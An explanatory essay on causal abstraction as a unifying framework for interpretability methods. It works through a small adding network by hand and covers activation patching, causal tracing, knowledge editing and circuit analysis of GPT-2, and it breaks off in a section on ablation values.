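# Causal abstraction as a common framework for interpretability methods

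## When does a simple algorithm correctly describe a neural network?

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. It comes from the study of causality, where the question was how a few large quantities could accurately describe a system of many small, entangled ones. Researchers have applied it to weather patterns and human brains, and since the mid-2010s to artificial neural networks. Its use on neural networks is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithm a trained network runs. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2023) proposes the theory as the foundation of that field and recasts many of the field's methods in its terms.

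Anyone who has a neural network's weights can trace every multiplication from input to output and overwrite any number along the way. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, a plain-language account of the theory, points out that such a trace doesn't answer the questions people actually ask, such as whether the model treats groups fairly or will perform well on unfamiliar input. For those questions, people want a short algorithm with named quantities. But a short algorithm can match all of a network's answers and still be wrong about how the network reaches them.

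### Networks and algorithms as causal models

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list, in which every entry is a weighted sum of entries from the previous list, usually followed by a non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries are called neurons, and their values on a particular input are called activations. For each input, the activations of a layer with four neurons form a point in a four-dimensional activation space. A direction in that space is a fixed weighted sum of neurons, such as 0.6 times one plus 0.8 times another. How far a point lies along a direction is a single number, and when the direction runs along an axis, that number is the activation of one neuron.

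A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values, and one mechanism per variable, which is a function that determines the variable's value from the values of the others. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues leave out probability because the networks they study are deterministic. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its neurons and whose mechanisms are its weighted sums. A short algorithm can also be a causal model. For example, S = X + Y, O = S + Z takes three digits as input and has one intermediate variable, S, and one output, O.

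An intervention replaces the mechanism of one or more variables with a constant and lets everything downstream follow. Feed the algorithm 1, 2 and 3, and S comes out at 3 and O at 6. Now fix S at 8. O becomes 8 + 3 = 11, while X and Y stay at 1 and 2, even though 1 + 2 is not 8. That mismatch is deliberate: intervening cuts S loose from its causes, so whatever then happens to O is the doing of S alone. (The theory also admits interventions that edit a mechanism instead of replacing it with a constant. It needs these to describe steering, in which researchers add a fixed amount to an activation.)

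### One swap, worked by hand

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical network that adds three digits x, y and z, storing x + y at one location and z at another. The network below does the same job less tidily. It has one hidden layer of four neurons. We write s for x + y, but no neuron holds this sum.

```
h1 = 0.6s - 0.8z
h2 = 0.8s + 0.6z
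h3 = x - y
h4 = 0
output = -0.2*h1 + 1.4*h2 + 0*h3 + 2*h4
```

The output always equals x + y + z, because the coefficients of s sum to −0.12 + 1.12 = 1 and those of z sum to 0.16 + 0.84 = 1. Neuron h3 varies with the input but does not affect the output. Neuron h4 is always zero, though changing it would change the output.

Suppose someone proposes that the network adds x and y first and then adds z, as in S = X + Y, O = S + Z. The network's correct answers are no evidence for this order, since adding y and z first, or all three at once, gives the same answers. An interchange intervention can distinguish these possibilities. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines it as running the model on a base input while setting a chosen part of the model to the value that part would take on a source input. Geiger (2023) notes in *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic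 Interpretability via Causal Abstraction* that many researchers know this operation as activation patching.

Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3), with output 6, and the source input is (4, 4, 6), with output 14. S, the sum of the first two numbers, is 3 on the base and 8 on the source. If we run the algorithm on the base but set S to its source value, it returns 8 + 3 = 11. If the network works this way, it must also return 11 when we run it on the base and set some part of it to that part's source value.

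On the base input, h1 is −0.6 and h2 is 4.2. On the source input, they are 0 and 10. Swapping h2 alone gives −0.2 × (−0.6) + 1.4 × 10 = 14.12. Swapping h1 alone gives 1.4 × 4.2 = 5.88. Swapping both gives 14, the source's answer, because the two neurons together encode z as well as s, so the swap transfers the source's z = 6 along with its s = 8.

An intervention can also target a direction instead of a single neuron. The combination 0.6h1 + 0.8h2 equals (0.36 + 0.64)s + (−0.48 + 0.48)z = s, and the orthogonal combination −0.8h1 + 0.6h2 equals z. Switching from h1 and h2 to these two combinations is a rotation, which is one kind of coordinate change (an invertible re-description of the activations). In the new coordinates, the base is (3, 3) and the source is (8, 6). Replacing only the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (8, 3). Rotating back gives h1 = 0.6 × 8 − 0.8 × 3 = 2.4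 and h2 = 0.8 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 8.2, so the output is −0.48 + 11.48 = 11.

So S is in the network, but not in any single neuron. Real networks often seem to be like this. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out that swapping neurons assumes a variable sits in a particular set of them, whereas networks often spread a variable over overlapping directions. It recommends the same fix, which is to rotate the base and source activations, swap the relevant part, rotate back and let the run continue. Here the right rotation was easy to find from the weights, but on a real network researchers have to search for it. One common method, distributed alignment search, freezes the network and trains the rotation until swaps reproduce the algorithm's outputs (*Arithmetic in the Wild*, 2026).

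The stray value 14.12 comes from a layer state that no input produces. Geiger stresses that interchange interventions, unlike arbitrary perturbations, only install values that the network takes on some input. That is true of h2 = 10 but not of the whole layer. With h1 = −0.6 and h2 = 10, the layer encodes s = 7.64 and z = 6.48, which no three digits produce. The swap along the direction comes closer, leaving h1 at 2.4 and h2 at 8.2, which occur together on the input (4, 4, 3). But h3 keeps its base value of −1, while (4, 4, 3) gives 0, and no two digits have a sum of 8 and a difference of −1. So no input produces this layer state either, which is harmless here only because the output ignores h3.

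### The exact condition

One successful swap could be luck, so the theory requires agreement across all swaps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains in everyday terms that a high-level description is causally correct if intervening on it has the same effects as intervening on the system it describes. Making this precise requires specifying which intervention on the network corresponds to which intervention on the algorithm.

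Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues write the alignment as a pair, Π and π. Π divides the network's variables into non-overlapping cells, with one non-empty cell for each variable of the algorithm and one cell, possibly empty, for leftovers. π gives each variable of the algorithm a value map, which translates the values of its cell into values of that variable. A value map may be undefined for some cell values. In the adding network, a is the coordinate 0.6h1 + 0.8h2 and b is the coordinate −0.8h1 + 0.6h2. The cell for S contains only a, and its value map translates a = 8 into S = 8 but is undefined at a = 7.64. The input digits are aligned with X, Y and Z, the output is aligned with O, and b, h3 and h4 are leftovers.

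The alignment determines two more maps. The first, τ (tau), applies all the value maps to a complete state of the network, which has a value for every variable, and yields a complete state of the algorithm. The second, ω (omega), translates interventions, so that fixing a whole cell of the network at some value becomes fixing the matching variable of the algorithm at the translated value. An intervention that includes a leftover variable, or only part of a cell, has no translation, and the theory does not constrain it.

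With L for the network, H for the algorithm, i for an intervention, L_i for the network after that intervention, and Solve for the state in which all the mechanisms hold at once, the condition is:

**τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))**, for every i that ω can translate.

The left side is the state reached by intervening on the network, running it, and translating the result. The right side is the state reached by translating the intervention, applying it to the algorithm, and running the algorithm. If the two states always match, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment.

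In the worked swap, i fixes the inputs at 1, 2 and 3 and the coordinate a at 8. The network then has b = 3, h3 = −1, h4 = 0 and output 11. Applying τ discards b, h3 and h4 and leaves X = 1, Y = 2, Z = 3, S = 8, O = 11. Making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm gives the same five values. The abstraction is exact because the two also agree in every other case. In the new coordinates the output is a + b, and b equals z unless we intervene on it, so the output is a + z for any value of a, just as O is S + Z.

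Neurons fail as cells for S in two ways. The neuron h2 alone does not permit a value map, because it takes the value 4.8 both on (1, 2, 4), where S should be 3, and on (3, 3, 0), where S should be 6. As the journal article warns, the abstraction does not hold if two inputs can leave a cell in the same state while the algorithm assigns its variable different values. The pair h1 and h2 does permit a value map, since together they determine s, but swapping the pair also swaps z, as the output of 14 showed. Adding h3 or h4 to a cell changes nothing, because neither ever affects the output. No set of whole neurons works, which supports the complaint in *Parasite Features* (2026) that a definition restricted to neurons may be too strict.

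An algorithm can pass this test even if its connections are far simpler than the network's, which Geiger, Lu and colleagues consider an advantage of the theory. In the adding network, for example, z feeds both neurons that drive the output, while in the algorithm Z has no influence on S.

More than one algorithm can pass the test for the same network. Here, the mix h2 − 0.5h1 − 0.5h3 equals y + z on every input. The hidden layer also determines x and z, so we can use the mix as one coordinate and x and z as two others. The output is then x plus the mix, which makes T = Y + Z, O = X + T an exact abstraction of the network too. This is possible because the idle neuron h3 preserves enough information to tell x and y apart. The condition therefore doesn't justify saying that the network adds x and y first.

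### Dropping variables, merging variables, merging values

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also show that every alignment can be broken down into three operations on the network's variables. Marginalization removes variables and connects their inputs directly to the variables that depended on them. Variable merge combines a group of variables into one, whose value is the list of their values. Value merge combines values that the description doesn't need to distinguish. After the coordinate change, the adding network mostly needs marginalization, which removes b, h3 and h4 and replaces the path from z through b to the output with a direct link.

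Merging values requires judgement. The article borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Scarlet and crimson can safely be merged into the value "red" because they have the same effect on the bird. It would be misleading to say that the crimson made it peck, since any red would have.

The article's own example does not meet that standard. It starts from a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. One hidden neuron computes ReLU(x1 − x2), another ReLU(x2 − x1), and a third x1 + x2, and the output is half their total. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues drop the third neuron, merge the other two into a pair, then reduce the pair's values to a single bit that records whether the first number is larger. (They print the test for the bit as "first neuron at least zero", which is true of every ReLU output; they must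 have meant "above zero".) The final algorithm returns the first number if the bit is 1 and the second if it is 0. It agrees with the network on every input, and they present it as an exact abstraction.

The algorithm is not a causal abstraction of the network under their definition, as a single interchange intervention shows. With (1, 4) as the base and (7, 2) as the source, the pair of neurons holds (5, 0) on the source, so the bit is 1. When that pair is put into the run on the base, the network returns half of 5 + 0 + 1 + 4, which is 5. The algorithm, with its bit set to 1, returns the first number, which is 1. The results differ because the network's output depends on the size of the gap between the two numbers, which the bit discards. An algorithm that keeps the pair instead of reducing it to a bit is a sound abstraction. The mistaken abstraction is still a useful example of two models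 that agree on every ordinary input but differ under intervention.

Their larger example is a hand-built network that judges whether two pairs of shapes match, meaning that the shapes are equal within both pairs or unequal within both. The output formula, as printed, gives the opposite label. When the shapes are equal within both pairs, the two output neurons tie at zero, and the rule labels a tie False, but the correct label is True. The authors checked the network with code in a companion notebook, so the error may be only in the printed formula.

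### When the match is only partial

The exact condition is all or nothing, and a trained network will rarely satisfy it perfectly. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore define a graded version, which needs a similarity measure, Sim, to compare the two final states, a probability distribution over the interventions to try, and a statistic, Stat, to boil the individual scores down to one number:

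**Stat, over interventions i drawn from the distribution, of Sim(τ(Solve(L_i)), Solve(H_ω(i)))**

Interchange intervention accuracy, the most familiar score of this kind, is one choice of Sim, distribution and Stat. Sim is 1 if the network and the algorithm give the same output and 0 otherwise, the distribution is over interchange interventions, and Stat is the average. The score is then the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm agree. If every base input is also its own source, the score is ordinary accuracy on the task.

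The adding network is small enough to score completely. Its thousand possible inputs make a million ordered pairs of base and source, and counting the pairs on which network and algorithm agree exactly gives these figures for four candidate homes of S:

| Part that receives the source value | Output on the worked pair (algorithm: 11) | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 5.88 | 1.07% |
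| h2 | 14.12 | 1.35% |
| h1 and h2 together | 14 | 10% |
| 0.6h1 + 0.8h2 | 11 | 100% |

Swapping both neurons scores 10% because it returns the source's total, which is right only when base and source share the same z, as one pair in ten does. The score for h2 is 1.35% if the output must be exactly equal to the right answer, and 12% if it only has to round to the right whole number. If the statistic is the largest error instead, the same alignment scores 9.72, from the base (0, 0, 0) and the source (9, 9, 9). Whoever runs the test chooses both the matching criterion and the statistic.

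A network's performance on its task does not show whether it runs the algorithm. For example, a network whose whole hidden layer is a single neuron holding x + y + z always adds correctly but does not run the algorithm. When S is aligned with that neuron, the swap on the worked pair returns 14 where the algorithm returns 11, and the score over all pairs is again 10%. Stanford AI Lab reports that some trained models also have perfect accuracy on the task but imperfect interchange intervention accuracy.

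Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied the method to a language task in 2021. Given a pair of template sentences with many quantifiers, negations and modifiers, the model had to classify whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. A logical procedure generates the labels by working up a tree of matching phrases, so the researchers had a ready-made algorithm to test. BERT, a widely used language model that they fine-tuned for the task, scored 88.5% on held-out examples, while a simpler recurrent network scored 46.3%. The researchers then searched BERT for places that might hold the tree's intermediate results and tested each candidate with interchange interventions. They found that BERT partially realised the tree and the recurrent network did not realise it at all. Partial realisation falls short of the exact condition, but it ties BERT's success to something inside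 the model, which accuracy scores alone could not do.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) studies the closest real counterpart to the adding network, a version of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, trained to sum three numbers between 1 and 10. The candidate algorithms represented different stages of the sum, with no numbers added, one particular pair added, or all three added. The researchers scored each candidate at every layer, using swaps that covered 256 dimensions of the activation space. The algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the complete sum scored perfectly at every layer.

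That is less impressive than it sounds. In the adding network, too, an algorithm whose only intermediate variable is P = X + Y + Z passes every test if P's cell is the whole hidden layer. Each swap then replaces the entire hidden layer with the source's, so the network outputs the source's total. Such an algorithm can hardly fail, so passing tells us almost nothing about how the network computes the sum. The candidates that add a pair first could easily fail, so their scores are more informative.

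## What does activation patching test?

Researchers who patch activations in language models often start with no algorithm in mind. They want to know which components of the network produce a behaviour, such as completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure, which uses two prompts and three runs. In the clean run, the network processes the Eiffel Tower prompt and the researcher stores its activations. In the corrupted run, it processes a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in". In the patched run, it processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with the stored clean value. If the network now answers "Paris", that component matters for the answer. The researcher then repeats the patched run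 for every other component.

The patched run is an interchange intervention, with the corrupted prompt as base and the clean prompt as source. (Some authors, as Geiger and colleagues note, stretch "activation patching" to cover ablations too, which overwrite an activation with a value meant to carry no information, such as zero.) What sets ordinary patching apart is what the researcher does with the result. In a test of causal abstraction, she compares the output with the one that an algorithm predicts. In ordinary patching, she measures how far the output has moved from the corrupted answer towards the clean one:

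**patching effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)**

In the adding network's worked example, the clean input is (4, 4, 6) and the corrupted input is (1, 2, 3). Patching h2 has an effect of (14.12 − 6) / (14 − 6), or 101.5%.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

The idea of crediting part of an effect to a component comes from causal mediation analysis, a framework for working out how much of a cause's influence passes through something in between. Geiger and colleagues define its three quantities with interchange interventions. For a change of input from x to x′ and a proposed mediator Z:

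- The total effect is the output on x′ minus the output on x.
- The direct effect is the output on x′ minus the output on x with Z patched in from x′.
- The indirect effect is the output on x′ minus the output on x′ with Z patched in from x.

Take x = (1, 2, 3), x′ = (4, 4, 6) and Z = h2. The total effect is 14 − 6 = 8, the direct effect is 14 − 14.12 = −0.12, and the indirect effect is 14 − 5.88 = 8.12. The direct effect is negative because the other route, through h1, slightly lowers the output.

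Z completely mediates the change if the indirect effect equals the total effect. Geiger and colleagues connect this to a small algorithm, the chain X → Z → Y. They merge all the network's inputs into X, the mediating neurons into Z and the outputs into Y, and marginalize everything else. If X does not feed Y directly in the resulting model, then Z completely mediates any change of input. This is because the output depends only on Z, so restoring Z's old value in the new run restores the old output.

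They describe the search for complete mediators as equivalent to this abstraction, but the result they state is only that the chain implies complete mediation. Complete mediation on a single pair of inputs does not imply the chain. For example, h1 is −0.6 on both (1, 2, 3) and (4, 3, 6), so h2 completely mediates the change in output from 6 to 13. On most other pairs h1 also changes, and the input affects the output through a path that bypasses h2. Complete mediation on every pair would rule out that second path, at least for the values of Z that some input produces. Even then, complete mediators are easy to find, since every full layer is one in a network without skip connections.

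### Patching a path

Patching a component changes everything downstream of it, so the result doesn't show which path the effect takes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two arrangements that ordinary patching can't distinguish. Component A may affect the output only through component B, or A may affect the output directly while B reads from A and boosts or cancels its signal. Path patching can tell them apart because it patches only the connection between a sender and a receiver.

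Geiger and colleagues express path patching as one interchange intervention nested inside another. In the inner run, the researcher gives the network the base input, sets the sender to its source value, and freezes chosen other components at their base values, so that the sender can affect the receiver only along the paths left open. She records the receiver's value. In the outer run, she gives the network the base input again and sets the receiver to the recorded value. When there are several receivers, each has its own inner run.

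The adding network is shallow, but z reaches the output along two paths, one through h1 and one through h2. (The definition allows only non-input variables as senders, so the sender here is an imagined extra neuron that copies z.) With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 4, 6), the sender changes from 3 to 6. For the path through h2, the inner run gives h2 = 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 6 = 6, and the outer run gives 0.12 + 8.4 = 8.52. For the path through h1, the inner run gives h1 = −3, and the outer run gives 0.6 + 5.88 = 6.48. Raising z by 3 therefore adds 2.52 to the base output of 6 through h2 and 0.48 through h1. Freezing makes no difference here, because nothing lies between z and the two neurons. In the algorithm S = X + Y, O = S + Z, a single arrow from Z to O represents both paths.

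### What the chain leaves unnamed

The chain has a middle variable, but its values are just lists of activations. Someone who proposes only the chain can predict only that swapping the whole middle will produce the source's output. That is much less than the claim that the middle holds x + y. Patching effects even rank the parts of the adding network differently from the accuracies found earlier:

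| Part that receives the source value | Patching effect on the worked pair | Interchange intervention accuracy as S, all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | −1.5% | 1.07% |
| h2 | 101.5% | 1.35% |
| h1 and h2 together | 100% | 10% |
| 0.6h1 + 0.8h2 | 62.5% | 100% |

Anyone looking for the most important component would pick h2, which is not S. The direction that is S comes third, because the change in x + y accounts for only 5 of the 8 points by which the outputs differ, and z accounts for the other 3. A large patching effect means that much of the difference between two runs passes through a location, but it doesn't establish what that difference represents.

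Naming the middle variable makes the test stronger because the researcher must then predict an output of 11, which neither input produces by itself. If she claims only that h2 matters, an output of 14.12 looks like a success.

### Choosing what to corrupt

Researchers try to control what information a patch carries by choosing the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching traces only the difference between the two prompts. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates those that store the prompt's language. Neither comparison detects a component that only registers that the answer should be a place.

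This control can mislead if the prompts vary too little. If the clean and corrupted inputs share the same z, as (4, 4, 3) and (1, 2, 3) do, patching h1 and h2 together gives 11, just as it would if those neurons held only S. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend exploring a network with narrow variations, and confirming a hypothesis with a wide range of prompts that vary all of its variables.

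Causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses no second prompt. The researcher adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens (the vectors that represent "Eiffel Tower" in the network) and then restores clean activations one place at a time. The restored activations come from a real input, but the run that receives them starts from noised embeddings that match no real input. Geiger and colleagues therefore classify the noise as a form of ablation.

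Zhang and Nanda compared corrupting prompts with noise to swapping in a similar subject. In one test, they used 145 pairs of factual prompts and patched the outputs of the MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. MLP layers are small feed-forward networks that act on each token separately. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16 at the subject's last token, which agrees with Meng and colleagues' account of where the model recalls facts. With swapped subjects, that peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, the swapped prompts gave the clearer result.

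Zhang and Nanda also tested a task where they could check their results against earlier work. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 small answers "Mary", and earlier researchers had worked out which of its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, are responsible. Noise and name swaps picked out different subsets of these heads. Noise also seems to break the mechanism under study. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the answer gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name, but after noise they split it 0.26 to 0.21 between the two names. Restoring a set of upstream heads that normally steer them brought back the full preference for the correct name after a name swap, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend using swapped prompts wherever they are available. The choice of token to corrupt also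 matters. When they altered the second "John", they missed most of the three name-copying heads, but when they altered the first "John" and "Mary", almost every variant of the method found all three.

### Sufficient or necessary

The researcher also chooses which way to patch. Denoising patches clean activations into the corrupted run to test which are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising patches corrupted activations into the clean run to test which are necessary to maintain it. In the adding network, both directions give an effect of the same size because the output is a weighted sum. Patching h2 raises the output by 8.12 in one direction and lowers it by 8.12 in the other.

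Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that denoising and noising can identify different components. Suppose a component C switches on only if A and B are both on, and that both are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. Restoring only A or only B in the corrupted run leaves C off, so denoising misses both. Switching off either one in the clean run turns C off, so noising finds both. If C needs only one of the two, denoising finds both and noising finds neither.

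Direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. With the clean input as x′, the indirect effect is the damage that noising does, and the direct effect is whatever denoising fails to restore. If C requires both A and B, then A's direct effect, its indirect effect and the total effect are all 1. By this measure A completely mediates the change, and so does B. If either A or B is enough, A's direct and indirect effects are both 0, but the total effect is still 1. Patching effects are shares of the total effect only when the components' contributions are additive.

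Real networks have both patterns. A head that depends on an earlier head resembles the first gate. Backup heads, which take over when researchers disable the usual ones, resemble the second. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70% of a lost contribution, so noising made the component look less than a third as important as it was. Denoising can overstate the importance of a late component. The component's clean value already includes the effects of everything upstream, so restoring it may restore the whole behaviour even though many earlier components were needed to produce that value.

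### Probability or logit difference

A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. Patching studies measure either the probability of the right answer or the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because the model's components add to logits, not to probabilities. Adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

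Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. The task with the two names has two such heads. After a name swap, the probability of the original answer was only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which put the cut-off for harmful heads at about −0.027. One of the two heads scored −0.022 and so was not detected using probability, but both were detected using the logit difference.

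The choice of measure also affects where in the model a fact seems to be located. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments with swapped subjects, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens when they measured probability, but 1.22 times when they measured logit difference. Logit difference can mislead because a patch that simply damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and so look helpful. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the logits of the right and wrong answers separately.

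Meng and colleagues restored windows of neighbouring MLP layers together because restoring one layer did little. In Zhang and Nanda's replication, the peak effect for a window of five layers was 1.75 times the sum of the five single-layer effects. A peak at layer 16 may therefore reflect the combined effect of several layers rather than a special role for layer 16.

### Does finding a fact tell you where to edit it?

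Causal tracing became influential partly because Meng and colleagues used it to decide where to edit a model. Their editing method, ROME, changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model completes a prompt with a new, false fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such edits work better at the layers where tracing locates the fact.

They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts that it already completed correctly. For every fact and layer, they computed a normalised tracing effect, restoring five MLP layers at a time. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at one of nine layers, and scored each edit by the fraction of the possible gain in the false answer's probability that it achieved. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most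 other layers it was close to zero. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, tracing effect alone 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%.

Those figures partly reflect ROME's high scores, which averaged above 96% at every layer but the last and left little variation for tracing to predict. Much of the 94.7% may come from the last layer's failures. Hase and colleagues' further experiments address most of this concern. They tried three more editing methods and four variants of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Layer choice explained an average of 58.5% of the variance across these conditions, leaving much more unexplained, but the tracing effect still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when they fine-tuned the model to give the true answer on a noised prompt, a task they had designed to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible.

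They interpret tracing and editing as answering different questions, and don't conclude that tracing is wrong about where the model carries a fact. In the adding network, for example, neuron h4 is always zero, so patching it from any source has no effect. Yet rewriting h4 to output 2.5 on the input (1, 2, 3) changes the network's output from 6 to 11. The edit succeeds even though h4 carried nothing, because it adds a mechanism that the network didn't have. Patching concerns only the values that the network computes on its inputs.

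A successful edit also doesn't reliably show where a behavior is located. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined a method that makes Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, more truthful by adjusting 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. Its inventors had chosen the heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. With the original adjustments, those heads clearly beat random ones. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible adjustment for any given set of heads. With these adjustments, 16 random heads often did as well as the chosen 16, and about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. Of 24 random heads adjusted one at a time, five were just as effective, and none of the five had stood out in the original selection.

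Later work on editing suggests that tracing is a better guide to the rough area to edit than to the exact layer. Hase and colleagues grant that it helped identify the subject's last token as a good place to edit. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words rather than write from left to right. Tracing pointed to early and middle MLP layers at the last subject token, and edits also worked best at that token. But the best range of layers only partly overlapped with the traced one, so Park and Jo chose their layers by testing them. The traced layer can also change with the prompt's wording. In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording. The example covers only one fact and three prompts, but such variation makes it hard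 to choose a single layer to edit.

Findings are mixed on whether choosing components by analysis helps with unlearning, in which researchers train a model to lose particular knowledge. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) notes that studies of unlearning and editing report large gains from choosing components this way rather than at random, which contradicts its own earlier results. It suggests this is because factual knowledge depends mainly on MLP layers, whose circuits shift less during further training than those built from attention heads. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) compares its patching effect with a control. After unlearning through a selected 1% of the channels in each layer, patching the original model's activations back into those channels restored 62.8% of the target behaviour, against 8.7% for the same number of unselected channels in the same layers. Some gap was to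 be expected, since unlearning had changed only the selected channels. On one unlearning benchmark, choosing channels at random within each layer gave an average score of 0.728, compared with 0.770 for the method's own selection.

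## What does a circuit claim test?

Patching tests a network's components one at a time, while circuit analysis tests the claim that some subset of the components and connections is together enough to produce a behaviour. A researcher keeps the subset and ablates everything else, overwriting it with values that should carry no information. If the network still produces the behaviour, the subset is a circuit for it.

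In the adding network, h1 and h2 form a circuit for addition. If we replace h3 and h4 with their averages, the network still returns x + y + z on all thousand inputs.

### A circuit for choosing a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit behind the two-name task that Zhang and Nanda later used to compare patching methods. In those prompts, "John" occurs twice and the right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. Researchers still use it as a test bed, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). In the 2022 study, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

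Wang and colleagues propose that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Working backwards from the output with path patching, they assigned 26 of them to seven groups:

- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and pass on its position.
- Previous-token heads and induction heads work together to deliver the same signal. Induction heads ordinarily continue repeated patterns, so that after "A B … A" they raise the score of "B".
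- Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry the signal to the end of the prompt, where they steer the name movers away from "John".
- Three name movers copy the name they attend to into the output.
- Two negative name movers push the other way, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes.
- Eight more heads are backup name movers.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated all the other heads, and also the circuit's own heads at every token position where they had no assigned role. They replaced the ablated values with averages over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. These averages preserve the information that a name belongs at that point, but not which name occurred twice. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 lower than the full model's, so it recovered 87% of the model's performance. However, they left every MLP layer in place, and the 26 heads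 are not enough without them, since the model could not do the task when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer.

This score measures what circuit researchers call faithfulness. A high score doesn't show that the circuit contains everything the model uses. If a network runs two copies of the same mechanism and needs only one, either copy is perfectly faithful by itself. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked that the two still behaved alike. When they removed random sets of heads, or whole groups, the gap between the two stayed small. When they searched for the sets that would open the widest gap, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

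They also built a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers. It scored better on faithfulness than the full circuit, with a shortfall of only 0.1. But removing heads at random or in whole groups easily showed that it was incomplete, because the full model has other heads that replace the removed ones. When all three name movers are removed from the full model, the logit difference drops by only 5%.

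### An algorithm with a switch

Geiger and colleagues recast this kind of test as abstraction by an algorithm with three variables: the input, the output and a switch. When the switch is 0, its default, the output is whatever the network would produce. When the switch is 1, the output is the behaviour that the circuit should preserve, and it is undefined for inputs that the behaviour doesn't cover. Under the alignment, ablating everything outside the circuit corresponds to setting the switch to 1. Geiger and colleagues state that the algorithm describes the network exactly if and only if the circuit preserves the behaviour.

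As printed, the definition has a small gap. Given a state of the network, τ sets the switch to 0 if the components that lost incoming connections hold the values they would normally have on that input. But setting h4 to zero in the adding network changes nothing, so τ gives 0 after an intervention that should have set the switch to 1. The problem disappears if we compare only the outputs. (The sentence that introduces the translation also refers to the output, whereas the formula sets the switch.)

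The more important limitation is that none of the three variables stands for x + y, a repeated name or the position of a name. The test of h1 and h2 therefore gives the same result whether those neurons store x + y and z or a single running total. Geiger and colleagues make this point about a method closely related to circuit analysis, in which researchers try to erase a concept from a network's activations. Such ablations can show that the network uses the concept, but not how.

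Testing a claim about a head's role therefore requires an algorithm with a variable for that role. For example, testing the claim that the duplicate-token and induction heads encode the position of the first "John" requires a position variable, and source sentences in which the position differs while other things stay the same. Wang and colleagues ran something close to this experiment. When they patched in those heads' outputs from sentences with an altered position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads directly. Patching from sentences with a different repeated name in the same positions gave less than 8% of that drop. So most of what these heads contribute is information about position rather than the name itself, which the 87% faithfulness score could not have shown.

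The evidence for the name movers instead comes from their weights. If one of these heads attends fully to a name, it puts that name among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The proposed algorithm relies on spotting the repeated name, so it predicts that repeating both names will confuse the model. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence with a second mention of "Mary", the model preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they added another "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

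### The ablation value is part of the claim

Which value counts as carrying no information? In the adding network, take the input (1, 2, 3), whose output is 6, and remove S by overwriting the direction 0.6h1 + 0.8h2:

| Replacement for x + y | Output |
|---|---|
| Zero | 3 |
| Mean over random digits, which is 9 | 12 |
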